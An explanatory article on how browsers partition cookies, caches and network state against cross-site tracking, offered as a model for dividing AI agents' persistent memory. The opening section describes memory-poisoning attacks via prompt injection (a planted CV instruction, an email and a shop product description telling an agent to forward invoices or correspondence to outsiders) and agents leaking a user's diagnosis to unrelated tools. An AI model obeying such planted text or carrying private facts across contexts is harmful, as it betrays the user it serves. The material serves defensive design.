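# Browser state partitioning as a model for partitioned agent memory

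## Cookies, agent memory and the problem they share

Browser state partitioning divides the data that websites leave in a web browser into a separate store for each website the user visits. This prevents a company whose content appears on many websites from using one stored identifier to recognise the same person on all of them. AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out tasks by calling other services, now store notes about the user that last from one conversation to the next. Their designers must decide, as browser makers did, whether to divide the stored data and how.

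### Cookies and third parties

HTTP, the protocol browsers use to fetch pages, does not by itself give a server a way to tell whether two requests came from the same person. With cookies, the server attaches a short string to its reply, and the browser stores the string and returns it with later requests to that server. *Cookies* (Bingler, West and Wilander, 2026), the draft revision of the internet standard, gives the example of a session identifier, `SID=31d4d96e407aad42`. The string has no meaning of its own, but the server uses it to look up the matching login or shopping basket in its records. A cookie is one kind of *state*, which here means anything a browser or an agent keeps and can read back later.

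Most web pages include content from more than one site. A news page, for example, may load its adverts, video player and fonts from other companies' servers. A site whose content is embedded in another site's page is called a *third party*. The site in the address bar is the *top-level site*, which browsers identify by its scheme (usually https) and registrable domain (such as example.com).

Cookies make tracking possible because browsers can also send them with requests for embedded content. Mozilla's *Introducing State Partitioning* (2021), which describes the feature in Firefox, gives an example in which foo.com and bar.com both embed something from tracker.com, perhaps a one-pixel image. When a user opens foo.com, the browser requests the image, and tracker.com's reply sets a cookie containing an identifying number. When the user later opens bar.com, the browser requests the image again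 and sends tracker.com the same number. Tracker.com can now connect the two visits, and if it has content on thousands of sites, it can assemble much of the user's browsing history. Bingler and colleagues call this ability to correlate a user's activity the primary privacy risk of cookies, and consider it worst when the sites seem unconnected.

The same mechanism is also useful. MDN's *Third-party cookies*, a page in a reference work for web developers, describes an imaginary company with a shop, a forum and a service desk on three separate domains, each with a sign-in box from a fourth, auth.site. The customer signs in only once because auth.site can read the same cookie on all three. A browser has no technical means of telling this cookie from the tracker's, so partitioning treats all third-party cookies alike. It stores each one under both its owner's name and the top-level site's (*double-keying*),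 so neither the tracker nor the sign-in box can read the same cookie across sites.

### Agents and their memory

Like HTTP, a language model keeps no state between requests. It receives a text, the *context*, and produces more text. To use anything from an earlier call, it needs other software, the *agent host*, to supply that information again. The host runs the model, stores its memory and connects it to *tool servers*, which are outside services that the agent calls for data or actions, such as reading mail or placing an order.

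Many of these connections now use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting tools to AI applications. The application, called the host, opens a separate client for each server. A server should receive only the information it needs, and should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. The host keeps the full conversation history and gathers what the servers return. A mail server and a shop's server are therefore already separate, but their data can mix when one model reads the output of both and writes the next request to either.

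"Memory" is used loosely in this field. *Agent memory*, a guide from the industry's Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), applies the word to anything that persists beyond a single model call, including the saved position of a half-finished job. The narrower term *persistent memory* means information that the host keeps after a session ends and may give to the model in later sessions. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) divides persistent memory into facts about the user or the environment, records of past actions and their results, and procedures, which are stored sequences of steps that the agent can load and follow. Errors in procedures are the most dangerous because procedures directly govern what the agent does.

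The memory store in consumer products is already broad. ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved memories, files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the user's plan and region, according to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*. Claude saves details about the user's role, projects, working style and the people in their life, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. The feature is on by default for individual plans, but it leaves out health, religion, politics and similar subjects unless the user switches them on.

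Who writes all this? Sometimes the user does, by telling the assistant to remember something. More often the model decides. Dash and colleagues distinguish four routes into long-term memory:

- An explicit instruction tells the agent what to store, and the agent stores it as given.
- The host's standing instructions tell the model to save whatever seems relevant, and the model applies that policy to whatever it reads.
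- The conversation grows too long or comes to an end, and the model condenses it into a summary that the host keeps.
- The agent finishes a task and turns the steps it took into a reusable procedure.

Tool results have no separate route into memory, but they can still be stored because they are in the context when the model decides what to keep. They may even contain an explicit instruction to remember something, which is the first route in the list. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents (2026)* therefore counts any observable text that can influence what the agent stores as part of the attack surface. A letter from a clinic or a sentence on a stranger's web page can become a memory even though the user never typed it.

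The way back into the context is simple. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, a benchmark for attacks on agent memory, write it as a cycle. Call the user's request in session $t$ $x_t$, and the memory left by the previous session $M_{t-1}$. The host first retrieves some entries,

$$c_t = \rho(M_{t-1}, x_t),$$

and places them in front of the request. The model then works through the session, calling tools as it goes, which leaves a record $\tau_t$ of everything that was said and done. Finally the host updates the store,

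$$M_t = U(M_{t-1}, \tau_t).$$

The retrieval step $\rho$ may just search for the entries closest in meaning to the request. The update $U$ may extract facts, merge them with old ones or rewrite them. The timing of updates varies by product, and Claude saves during the chat, not after it. In this general form, retrieval takes two inputs, the whole memory and the request. It does not take the origin of an entry or the destination of the answer as a separate input. With a *partition*, the host instead picks a label, the *partition key*, and runs $\rho$ only on the part of the memory filed under it.

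### One assistant, three servers

Suppose an assistant is connected to a mail server, a clinic's server and a shop's server. The user asks it to explain a letter from the clinic that reports a diagnosis of coeliac disease, which is treated with a lifelong gluten-free diet. The host saves the diagnosis. (Under Claude's default settings it would not, so suppose that the user has allowed sensitive subjects to be saved or that the host has no such filter.) A week later the user asks the assistant to order food from the shop, and a few days after that, to write to an employer asking for time off on the morning of a follow-up appointment.

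The assistant needs the memory to order food, because otherwise it would fill the basket with ordinary bread and pasta. The shop needs only the order, not the diagnosis behind it. The letter to the employer should leave out the diagnosis unless the user chooses to include it, but a search by meaning may well retrieve it, since the request and the memory both concern the clinic.

If the diagnosis ends up in that letter, the result is *cross-context leakage*, the use or disclosure of information from one setting in another where it does not belong. This is a confidentiality failure that can happen without an attacker. *AI Agents and Memory*, a policy brief from the US think tank New America, describes a similar case in which an agent infers a user's health status from a calendar entry and passes it to an unrelated tool. Leakage can also occur through a web search. OpenAI notes that ChatGPT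 may use remembered details, such as dietary preferences, to word a search. A search for gluten-free restaurants helps the user but also reveals information about the user to the search provider. Whether that counts as leakage depends on what this user would accept in this setting, so it cannot be determined from the stored fact alone.

The other harm is *memory poisoning*, in which someone plants false facts or instructions in persistent memory to affect a later session. This is a failure of integrity, because the store contains something that nobody entitled to write there would have written. It usually begins with *prompt injection*, text in a page, message or tool result that the model follows as if it were the user's instruction. (The Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man calls this indirect prompt injection, to distinguish it from an attacker typing into the chat.) *Prompt injection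 is not SQL injection*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives the example of a recruiter's system that uses a model to score a CV. An applicant can write an instruction into the CV, and the model may follow it because language models do not distinguish data from instructions, as an NCSC technical director explains in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*.

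Memory makes such an injection last. An ordinary injection works only while the planted text is in the context, but Dash and colleagues point out that poisoning a memory takes only one successful write. Yang and colleagues give the example of an email containing the false claim that the user likes to have outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory may leak one invoice, while an agent that stores the claim as a preference may forward every later invoice, even long after the email has left the context.

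The three-server assistant is vulnerable to the same trick. A product description from the shop could include a line saying that this customer wants copies of all correspondence sent to some outside address. If the host saves the line as a preference, a copy of the letter to the employer goes to a stranger, even though the shop's server has had no contact with the mail server. The poisoning has also caused a leak, so the two harms can occur together.

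Dash and colleagues attacked two agent systems, OpenClaw and Hermes, and report an average success rate of about 50%, counting an attack as successful if the planted content, or a paraphrase of it, ended up in memory. Yang and colleagues inserted a single poisoned tool result into long runs of tasks on five open-source memory systems. The poisoned result affected later tasks in all five systems, though the extent varied considerably.

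Companies have also tried to plant memories in the AI assistants that the public uses. Microsoft (2026) found web pages with buttons whose links open an assistant with a prompt already filled in, including an instruction to remember some company as the best one to recommend. Search Engine Journal's *Microsoft*, a trade-press account of the research, reports over 50 hidden prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. The count does not show how many of these attempts worked. This method is hard to stop with any defence that relies on where text came from, because the planted words arrive in the box where the user types. The study by Dash and colleagues explicitly excludes attackers who can put text there.

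A defence against one harm may do little about the other. *ClawMMU* (Hu, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design in which text from an untrusted source cannot trigger a payment even if it has fooled the model, and states that the design does not guarantee the confidentiality of what the model can read. Conversely, a host could keep every note from the clinic away from the mail server and still store a false note from the clinic.

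### One user, several settings

Keeping one user's memory separate from another's is accepted practice, and memory products commonly have a layer tied to a single person or account. Anthropic lets the owners of a business account switch memory off for everyone, but they cannot read or edit what Claude has stored about an individual member. Finer divisions are harder to get right. AAIF recounts a test by Margalit and colleagues of their own live memory service. The separation between customers held, but a narrower check inside one customer's store failed at first because an agent could bypass it by requesting an entry by its ID. This evidence comes from only one service.

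The open question is how to divide the memory of a single user. Rules about who may read what are little help, since the diagnosis, the food order and the letter all belong to the same person, who may read every one of them. Only the setting differs. Browsers had the same difficulty, all the cookies in a browser being one person's, and they had an obvious key to hand in the top-level site. Bingler and colleagues describe the address bar as the only security context directly exposed to users. An agent has no address bar. One request may involve the clinic, the shop and the mail server within a minute, and the program that reads the memory is no outside tracker but the user's own assistant. The proposals for what to do instead fall into four positions:

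- Give each tool server or data source its own partition, so that the agent can read what came from the clinic only when it is dealing with the clinic.
- Give each task, project or audience its own partition, so that memory follows the purpose of the work or the people who will see the result.
- Keep one store, label every entry with its provenance (where it came from and what it was derived from), and have the host check the label before the entry enters the context or drives an action.
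- Keep one shared memory and rely on the model to judge, as a discreet human assistant would, what to use and what to leave unsaid.

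## How browsers partition cookies, storage and caches

Before contacting a server, an unpartitioned browser looks up cookies by the server's name alone. Double-keying adds the top-level site to the lookup, so the same server has a separate set of cookies, or *jar*, on each site the user visits.

### One tracker, several jars

Take foo.com and bar.com again, with their image from www.tracker.com. Suppose that the tracker's server gives a new number to every browser that arrives without one. Mozilla writes Firefox's double keys with a caret between the two parts, and the lookups then go like this:

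| Page the user opens | Jar without partitioning | Number in it | Jar with double-keying | Number in it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| foo.com | `www.tracker.com` | 7183 | `www.tracker.com^http://foo.com` | 7183 |
| bar.com | `www.tracker.com` | 7183 | `www.tracker.com^http://bar.com` | 2046 |
| foo.com again | `www.tracker.com` | 7183 | `www.tracker.com^http://foo.com` | 7183 |
| tracker.com itself | `www.tracker.com` | 7183 | `www.tracker.com` | 5590 |

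With double-keying, the browser uses an empty cookie jar on bar.com and sends no cookie, so the server treats the user as new and issues a new ID, 2046. The server can still recognise the user on a second visit to foo.com, but nothing in the cookies connects 7183 with 2046. The last row also matters because a tracker could otherwise get people to visit its own site once and then look for that cookie on every other site.

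Firefox's earlier defence blocked cookies from about 3,000 known trackers. A tracker could avoid the block by registering a new domain, and Mozilla's engineers say adding that domain to the list often took months. Double-keying needs no such list and still lets embedded content use cookies, so a video player embedded on foo.com can remember its settings there.

### Why the second key is the site in the address bar

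Firefox's second key is the scheme plus the registrable domain, the part of a hostname that someone can register. The registrable domain of news.example.com is example.com, and that of shop.example.co.uk is example.co.uk.

Browsers could partition more finely by using the full host name in the key. A reader who moved from news.example.com to sport.example.com would then enter a new partition, and the video player would lose its saved settings. This would improve privacy only slightly, because the owner of example.com can set one ordinary cookie for the whole domain and recognise the reader on both hosts.

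A coarser key could leave out the scheme, as Safari does for its cache. The encrypted and unencrypted versions of a site then share a partition, even though anyone who controls the network can tamper with the unencrypted one. One partition per company would be coarser still, but a domain name does not show who owns it. Google tried letting companies declare which of their domains belong together through a feature called Related Website Sets, but listed it for removal in October 2025.

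*Protecting Browser State from Web Privacy Attacks* (Jackson, Bortz and colleagues, 2006) also gives a more principled argument for using a pair of sites as the label. It starts from the rule that only the site that stored something in the browser may read it back. Embedded content complicates this rule because two sites take part in storing it. When foo.com embeds a file from another server, foo.com learns that the browser has probably cached the file, and the other server knows exactly what it sent. Jackson and colleagues therefore allow a later read if each party learns no more from it than it learned when the browser stored the file. A read involving the same pair of sites passes this test. If bar.com embeds the file instead, it could learn from a cached copy about past browsing it had no part in, so the browser must make a separate entry for the new pair.

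### Everything else that can hold an identifier

A tracker can keep the number it uses to identify a user in places other than cookies. *SoK*, a survey of web tracking (Vekaria, Beugin and colleagues, 2025), describes "respawning", in which a script finds a surviving copy of the number after the user has cleared the cookies and writes it back. Because any browser feature that stores even one bit can contribute to this, browser makers had to partition much more than cookies.

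Mozilla partitions local storage and IndexedDB, which are designed to hold data for a site's scripts. A tracker can save an identifying number in either as easily as in a cookie. Mozilla also partitions the channels that pages from one site use to communicate, such as shared workers (background scripts that several pages can use). Otherwise, a tracker's frame on foo.com could pass its number directly to the tracker's frame on bar.com if both were open.

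The rest is network state, which browsers keep for speed or security and which nobody designed for storing identifiers:

- The HTTP cache keeps copies of downloaded files. A server can attach a version label, called an ETag, to a file, and the browser returns the label when it checks whether its copy is current. A server that gives each visitor a different label can use it as a cookie. Jackson and colleagues also built a cacheable script with a unique number inside it, which the script then added to every link on any page that loaded it.
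- The DNS cache remembers the numerical addresses of servers. A fast lookup suggests that the browser contacted that server recently. A tracker with its own name server can also give different browsers different addresses and recognise them by the address they use.
- TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, lets a returning browser present an identifier from its last session and skip part of the setup. The server issued that identifier, so it can recognise the browser.
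- Browsers keep connections open for reuse. If requests from foo.com and bar.com arrive over the same connection, the tracker's server can tell that they came from one browser. An unusually quick connection can also reveal that another page had already opened one.
- HSTS is a record of which domains the browser must contact over an encrypted connection. Each domain gives only one bit, but a tracker with 32 domains has 32 bits, enough to number about four billion browsers.

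MDN's *State Partitioning* lists 21 kinds of network state that Firefox partitions. A website can request access to its unpartitioned cookies through the Storage Access API, but it cannot request an exception for any of this network state.

Timing attacks are a separate danger because the attacker needs no content on the other site. A page can load a file from another site's server and measure how long it takes. If the file arrives much faster than comparable files the browser has never fetched, it was probably in the cache. Google describes an attack that uses this to learn about a user's search results. Some sites show a particular image when a search finds nothing, so an attacker can open a search in the user's account and then check whether that image is cached. If it isn't, the search probably found something. Meenan (2025), in *Intent to ship*, a proposal to Chrome's developers, notes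 that cached map tiles of Groom Lake, Nevada, suggest that the user lives there or has visited.

Partitioning removes both kinds of leak if it covers every store, but extending it to every store has taken years. Chrome did not partition blob URLs, which are temporary addresses for data held in the browser, until version 137 in May 2025. Agent hosts could easily leave similar gaps. For example, a host that separated its saved notes by tool server but kept a single set of conversation summaries for all servers would still carry information across the partitions.

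### Frames, finer keys and what they cost

A page can contain a frame, a second page displayed inside the first, and the frame may belong to another site. If the browser partitions its cache only by top-level site, the frame and the page around it share a partition. According to a bug report to WebKit, the project behind Safari's engine, an attacker whose frame appears on one of a site's pages can open that page in a pop-up window and probe the site's cached files from inside the frame.

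Chrome's cache key has three parts: the top-level site, the site of the frame making the request, and the address of the file. Google gives the example of an image hosted on x.example. When a page on a.example loads the image, Chrome stores it under (a.example, a.example, image). On b.example the key differs, so Chrome downloads the image again. Chrome also stores a separate copy for a c.example frame inside a.example, under (a.example, c.example, image). A subdomain of a.example with the same frame can reuse that copy, because the two site parts of the key ignore subdomains.

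For local storage and similar data, Chrome instead adds an "ancestor bit" to the key whenever a frame from another site stands between a frame and the top-level page, as Google's *Storage Partitioning* describes. Suppose a page from site A contains a frame from site B, which in turn contains a frame from A. A simple double key would treat the innermost frame as part of the top-level site, because both come from A. But B controls what surrounds that frame and could trick the user into clicking on something in it. With the ancestor bit, the innermost frame gets a separate store.

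Each addition to a key reduces what the browser can reuse. When Chrome partitioned its HTTP cache, the cache miss rate rose by about 3.6%, and Chrome loaded about 4% more bytes from the network. The first text or image on a page appeared about 0.3% later. Partitioning connections and other network state slowed page loading more. In February 2022, Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, reported a trial of the three-part approach, which includes both the top-level site and the frame's site in the key. Pages inside cross-site frames showed their first content about 5% later, and one reviewer called a slowdown on that scale "massive".

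The developers then replaced the frame's site with a single yes-or-no value, which records whether the request comes from a cross-site frame. All cross-site frames on a page can now share connections with one another, though not with the page itself. Chromium published new measurements in December 2022:

| What Chrome partitioned | Key, besides the address requested | Delay to first content, whole page | Delay to first content, cross-site frame |
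|---|---|---|---|
| HTTP cache, 2020 | top-level site and frame site | about 0.3% | not given |
| Network state, first trial | top-level site and frame site | about 0.5% | about 5% |
| Network state, second trial, Android | top-level site and yes/no value | 0.35% | 2.85% |
| Network state, second trial, desktop | top-level site and yes/no value | 1.00% | 1.84% |

The table cannot show exactly how much the coarser key saved, because the second trial's figures are medians and the first trial's are what Chromium calls very rough averages. But the delay in frames seems to have fallen considerably. The slowdowns are small in absolute terms, at about 10 milliseconds for the 1.00% on desktop and about 40 for the 2.85% on Android.

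Averages may hide larger losses for some sites. In the discussion of Meenan's proposal, Rick Byers, a Chromium reviewer, recalled "some real evidence of harm to users and businesses" from partitioning the cache in 2020. He also recalled an argument that small sites would lose most. A site that someone visits every day soon fills its own partition, but a shop they visit once a year can no longer reuse a font or script that another shop has already loaded. Byers asked whether anyone could measure this, but the discussion produced no figures. However, Chromium had pointed out in 2020 that sites often use different versions of the same popular library, so the shared cache had been saving less than people might suppose.

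### From a research extension to a default

Partitioning was proposed before most browsers implemented it. In a 2006 paper, Jackson and colleagues credit Felten and Schneider with describing cache timing attacks in 2000 and proposing to tag cached entries by domain. The 2006 paper came with SafeCache, an extension that partitioned Firefox's cache. Several thousand people downloaded it, and the researchers received no complaints about speed. They doubted that partitioning the DNS cache would be worth the trouble, though Firefox and Chrome both do it now.

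Around 2010, Mozilla's developers discussed double-keying cookies and worried that it would break logins through services such as Facebook Connect. Safari was the first to adopt partitioning, which it applied to its cache. Mozilla's *Intent to ship* notice for Firefox's network partitioning dates Safari's change to 2013, while Chromium's 2020 notice places it eight years earlier, which would be 2012. Tor Browser, a version of Firefox for anonymous browsing, also partitions third-party storage and deletes it when the user closes the browser, according to a 2022 comparison by Snyder, then director of privacy at the browser company Brave. Ordinary Firefox had a related mode called First Party Isolation, but users had to turn it on themselves, according to the XS-Leaks Wiki's *Partitioned HTTP Cache*.

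The large browsers then changed their defaults within about three years. Safari began to block third-party cookies in 2020, according to Vekaria and colleagues, and Chrome started partitioning its HTTP cache with version 86 late that year. Mozilla's *Firefox 85 Cracks Down on Supercookies* (2021) announced partitioned caches and connections for all Firefox users in January 2021. Firefox 86 added Total Cookie Protection, which partitions cookies and storage, for people who had chosen Strict protection. Version 90 extended it to private windows, and version 103 made it the default for everyone. Chrome scheduled its network-state partitioning for all users in January 2023 and has partitioned storage for all users since version 115.

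Google had planned to phase out third-party cookies in Chrome, but after several delays it announced in July 2024 that it would keep them and offer users a choice, as Fortune (2024) reported. In April 2025 it also dropped the planned prompt for that choice, according to Plausible, a web analytics company.

### The browsers in 2026

Chrome still allows unpartitioned third-party cookies by default. An embedded site can opt in to partitioned ones, through a feature called CHIPS, but a tracker has no reason to do so. Users can block third-party cookies in the settings, and Incognito mode blocks them automatically. The other browsers differ, as Vekaria and colleagues and the browser makers' own pages show:

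| Browser | Third-party cookies by default | Other third-party storage | HTTP cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safari | blocked | partitioned | partitioned by top-level registrable domain |
| Firefox | blocked for known trackers, otherwise partitioned | partitioned | partitioned by top-level scheme and registrable domain |
| Brave | blocked, with temporary partitioned storage where a third party needs it | partitioned, and deleted when the user closes the site | partitioned |
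| Chrome | allowed and unpartitioned | partitioned | partitioned by top-level site and frame site |
| Edge | follows Chrome, but blocks trackers on a list | follows Chrome | follows Chrome |

Partitioning varies even within one company's software. Android apps can show web pages through a component called WebView. Chromium's *Intent to Experiment*, a proposal for a still finer cache key, notes that WebView does not partition its HTTP cache.

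On an ordinary Chrome installation, tracker.com finds an empty local store on bar.com but receives the same cookie as on foo.com, so it can follow the user without the local store. In October 2025, Byers asked why Chrome should keep a partitioned cache under these conditions. Meenan answered that the cookie helps only a company with content on both sites. The partitioned cache still stops any page the user opens from testing for files that a bank serves only to logged-in customers, which would reveal where the user banks.

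Meenan wanted to relax cache partitioning for files so common that finding one in the cache reveals almost nothing, such as widely used analytics scripts and video players. Chrome would keep one shared copy of each. Mozilla's response was strongly negative. Daniel Bratell, a reviewer, estimated that 30% of the candidate files came from Google and asked whether a long enough list would defeat the purpose of partitioning. Byers found the performance gains underwhelming but approved the plan in December 2025, partly because small shops built on the same platform could share files again.

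Chromium's *Cache sharing for extremely-pervasive resources* limits the list of shared resources to 500 entries. Each must have appeared on more than 100,000 pages in each of the previous six months. Chrome uses the shared copy only when the user allows third-party cookies, and otherwise keeps the cache fully partitioned.

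## What partitioning did to tracking and to working websites

Once browsers partitioned cookies, trackers turned to other ways of following users across websites. Partitioning also broke services that had used shared cookies for ordinary purposes, so browser makers had to make exceptions for some third parties.

### How trackers got around the partitions

In the earlier example, tracker.com knew one user as 7183 on foo.com and as 2046 on bar.com. If foo.com links to bar.com, the tracker's script on foo.com can add `?uid=7183` to the end of the link. When the user clicks, the tracker's script on bar.com reads 7183 from the address, finds 2046 in its own partition and sends both numbers to the tracker's server. The server can now join the two histories, even though the browser kept the partitions separate. *Measuring UID Smuggling in the Wild* (Randall, Snoeren and colleagues, 2022) calls this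 UID smuggling, where UID stands for user identifier. Similarly, even if an agent's host stores two tool servers' memories separately, the text of a tool call can carry a fact from one server to the other.

Bounce tracking sends the user through the tracker's own site on the way to another site. The link on foo.com briefly opens tracker.com, which redirects the browser to bar.com. While tracker.com is open, it is the top-level site, so it can read its ordinary cookie, 5590 in the example, and record that 5590 went from foo.com to bar.com. It still can't tell that 5590, 7183 and 2046 are the same person, so it learns which sites the user moved between but not what they did there. An identifier in the link lets the tracker match the three, and Vekaria and colleagues report that trackers often combine the two methods.

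To measure both, Randall and colleagues built a crawler that started from 10,000 popular websites and took up to ten steps from each, clicking a link or an embedded frame each time. User identifiers were hard to tell from the many other values in web addresses, such as dates and session numbers, so they ran four copies of the crawler. Three simulated different users, and the fourth repeated each step of the first to simulate the same user returning. A value shared by different users could not identify any of them, and a value that changed when the same user returned was probably a session number. Many values appeared in only one crawl, often because each copy had received a different advert, so the researchers also checked the candidates by hand and discarded 577 of 1,581.

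The researchers found UID smuggling on 8.1% of the 10,814 distinct paths the crawler followed, and bounce tracking without smuggling on another 2.7%. An ordinary user would probably encounter less of it, because the crawler prioritised links to other sites and clicked on frames, which often hold adverts. The researchers also couldn't tell how much of the smuggling was a response to partitioning. They had made some copies of the crawler pose as Safari, which partitioned storage, and one as Chrome, which didn't, but the adverts varied too much for a comparison.

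By 2022 several browsers had defences against tracking through redirects. Safari deleted the data of a site that had only redirected the user, unless the user also visited and used that site directly. Brave skipped the tracker's site if the link contained the final address, and otherwise warned the user before continuing. Firefox cleared the storage of known trackers after 24 hours unless the user had opened the tracker's site in the previous 45 days, but its list of trackers lacked 11 of the 27 sites that seemed to exist only for smuggling. Blocking every site that redirects would not work, because some also show sign-in pages or do other useful work.

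Chrome had no such defence in 2022. According to Beugin and McDaniel (2026), in *Technical Report*, it has since added one against bounce tracking, but only for users who have chosen to block third-party cookies. Trackers have less need to bounce other Chrome users, whose third-party cookies still work on every site.

Some trackers now store their identifiers in the visited site's own storage, which partitioning does not restrict. The site runs the tracker's script as part of its own page, or its server passes the data on, and the identifier is kept in one of the site's own cookies. *From Third-Party to First-Party* (Böttger, Khouja and colleagues, 2026) reports such cookies on more than 54% of about 25,000 sites, visited using a Firefox that blocked third-party cookies. The study identified tracking cookies by their lifetime, length and uniqueness, so some may also serve other purposes,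 such as keeping out bots. Because each site still sets its own identifier, the tracker needs something more to connect one site's visitors with another's, such as a smuggled identifier or an email address that the user has typed into both.

Fingerprinting recognises a browser without storing an identifying number, by combining details such as window size and installed fonts into a distinctive pattern. Randall and colleagues cite an earlier study that found fingerprinting on almost a quarter of the 10,000 most popular sites.

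### A channel with no stored data

Two pages can also communicate through a limit that they share. Snyder, Karami and colleagues (2021), in *Pool-Party*, demonstrated this with WebSockets, which are connections that a page keeps open so that a server can send it updates. Chrome allowed 255 of them at once across all open pages. If a page on foo.com took all 255, a page on bar.com got an error when it asked for one. Two cooperating pages could turn this into a message:

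1. The sending page takes every available connection.
2. To send the number 18, it releases 19. (It always releases one more than the number, so that a zero differs from silence.)
3. The receiving page takes as many connections as it can, counts 19 and subtracts one.
4. The receiving page lets them go, and the sending page takes them all again for the next number.

Each round carries five bits, so seven rounds carry 35, more than enough to give everyone on Earth a different number. Sending all 35 bits took 0.6 seconds in Chrome and Edge and worked in all 100 trials. In Firefox and Tor Browser it took seven seconds and worked in just over 70% of trials. The method could even link a private window to an ordinary one in Firefox. No other sites were competing for connections in these trials, and the method works only if both pages are open at the same time, so it would be less reliable in normal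 browsing.

State partitioning doesn't stop this because neither page reads anything the other has stored. Even if each site had its own allowance of connections, an attacker who controls many sites could still use up the computer's total capacity, though this would be slower and the user might notice. Snyder and colleagues conclude that browsers can make such attacks impractical but can't rule them out, since every computer has finite resources. Apple and Brave fixed the weaknesses the researchers reported in their browsers. Google and Mozilla said they planned to, but had not done so when the study came out.

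### What broke, and how browsers made exceptions

Sign-in was the most common problem. In the earlier example of a company with three domains, a customer who has signed in at the shop through auth.site has to sign in again on the forum. Mozilla's *Storage access policy*, which describes Firefox's earlier block on known trackers, warned developers that share buttons would similarly treat users as logged out until they clicked. Advertisers would no longer be able to connect a purchase with an advert that the buyer had seen but not clicked.

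Mozilla expected one kind of advertising measurement to keep working under partitioning. The advertising network adds a parameter to the advert's link, and its script on the shop's page saves the parameter in the shop's own browser storage. This is technically very close to UID smuggling, although the parameter may identify only the click and not the person. A browser that removed every parameter from every link would break this measurement, along with many ordinary links.

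The Storage Access API lets an embedded service ask for its unpartitioned cookies. After the user has clicked or scrolled inside the frame from auth.site, the frame calls `requestStorageAccess`, and the browser grants the request, refuses it or asks the user. If the browser grants it, auth.site can read those cookies on the forum, but the grant doesn't extend to other sites that embed auth.site.

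It is hard to decide when to ask the user for permission. Safari always asks, while Firefox tries to avoid showing too many pop-ups. Mozilla's *Improving the Storage Access API in Firefox* explains that Firefox used to give a third party access on five sites before asking the user. In early 2022 Mozilla ended this automatic access for third parties the user had not recently interacted with. It also had to extend each grant from a single host name to the whole site, because someone who signed in at login.example.com appeared logged out on moving to example.com.

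**Firefox's automatic grants** are for services that never call the API. When a click opens a third-party pop-up, which many sign-in services use, Firefox may give that third party access on the page behind the pop-up. It does so if the user has interacted with the third party's own site in the past 30 days, or if the pop-up moves to another page and the user interacts with it there. Access lasts 30 days and renews each time the rule applies. A third party that redirects the user to another site can get access there for 15 minutes. Mozilla describes these rules as temporary and tells developers not to rely on them.

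**CHIPS** (Cookies Having Independent Partitioned State) is for services, such as a support chat or a video player, that need to store data for use on one site only. The service adds the `Partitioned` attribute to its cookie, and the browser double-keys the cookie. A browser that blocks other third-party cookies can safely allow this kind. CHIPS doesn't help auth.site, which needs the same cookie on all three domains.

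Under Google's **Related Website Sets**, a company with several domains submitted a list of them to a public file, which Chrome used to decide which sites could share cookies. When a user had blocked third-party cookies, a frame from one site in the set could still get its ordinary cookies on another through the Storage Access API, usually without asking the user. Some sites could join a set without having the same owner if they made their affiliation clear to users, for instance through shared branding.

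Google argued that users who know two sites belong together already expect them to share information. In *A First Look at Related Website Sets*, McQuistin, Snyder and colleagues (2024) tested whether users know which sites belong together. They asked 30 people to visit 20 pairs of real websites each and judge whether the sites in each pair were related. For pairs from the same set, participants answered "unrelated" 42 times out of 114 (36.8%). In each of those cases, Chrome could have let the two sites share data even though the user thought they were unrelated. For pairs that were not from the same set, 93.7% of answers were correct.

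The sample was small and included only sites with English pages. The results probably make the feature look better than it is, because the researchers recruited through social media and their own institutions, so the participants were likely to know more about the web than most people. Domain names only sometimes show that sites are related. It's easy to guess that autobild.de belongs with bild.de, but few people would connect nourishingpursuits.com with cafemedia.com. An agent host that let all of one company's tool servers share a partition would also be assuming that users know which servers belong to the same company.

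**FedCM**, short for Federated Credential Management, lets a service sign people in without a shared cookie. The forum sends the browser a request to sign the customer in with auth.site. The browser prompts the customer for consent, then passes only the information needed for the sign-in between the two sites. The Storage Access API would instead let auth.site read all its cookies.

### Google's retreat

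Google designed several of these exceptions for a Chrome without third-party cookies, as part of the Privacy Sandbox. It launched that project in August 2019 to replace the cookies with more than 25 new features, many of them for advertising. In January 2020 it promised to phase the cookies out within two years. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority began to investigate a year later, and Fortune reports that the regulator's objections forced a delay in 2022. *Longitudinal Adoption and Deprecation of the Privacy Sandbox Web APIs* (Beugin, Barford and McDaniel, 2026) reports that Chrome was restricting third-party cookies for 1% of its users by January 2024. The restriction still covered only that 1% when Google abandoned the phase-out in July.

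According to the CMA's *Investigation into Google’s ‘Privacy Sandbox’ browser changes*, the regulator proposed in June 2025 to release Google from its promises about the project, and did so in October. Google retired most of the project's features the same month. The company's announcement, *Update on Plans for Privacy Sandbox Technologies* (Chavez, 2025), gives low adoption as one reason. The retired features included Related Website Sets, the main advertising tools and IP Protection, which would have hidden users' internet addresses from third parties in Incognito mode. Google had been planning to launch IP Protection only months earlier (Google, 2025).

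Google kept CHIPS and FedCM, and Chavez describes both as widely adopted, which is generous for FedCM. *The Rise and Fall of Google's Privacy Sandbox* (Grib, Verna and colleagues, 2026) found FedCM on about 6% of sites, although the study loaded only landing pages and would have missed sites that use it only on a separate sign-in page.

### Partitioning as an option and as a default

CHIPS did spread. Grib and colleagues crawled the 10,000 most popular websites in Chrome every week from June 2025 to January 2026. The crawler usually accepted the cookie banner on between 3,200 and 3,800 sites a week. About 50% of those sites used CHIPS, but 75% still set persistent, unpartitioned third-party cookies. Further crawls up to July 2026 showed no significant change.

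CHIPS looks much rarer when you count cookies instead of sites. For *Intractable Cookie Crumbs* (2025), Rasaii, Dao and colleagues crawled several thousand sites with Chrome in January 2025 and found 3,177 different tracking cookies, only 40 of them partitioned. In 26 of those 40 cases, the same tracker had also set an unpartitioned cookie, and in nine of those the two cookies had the same value. Chrome stores and sends both versions, so the partitioned copy gave users no protection. Beugin and colleagues found a similar gap in Chrome's usage statistics and web crawls, where CHIPS appeared on about 34.5% of page loads but accounted for 6.7% of third-party cookies on average.

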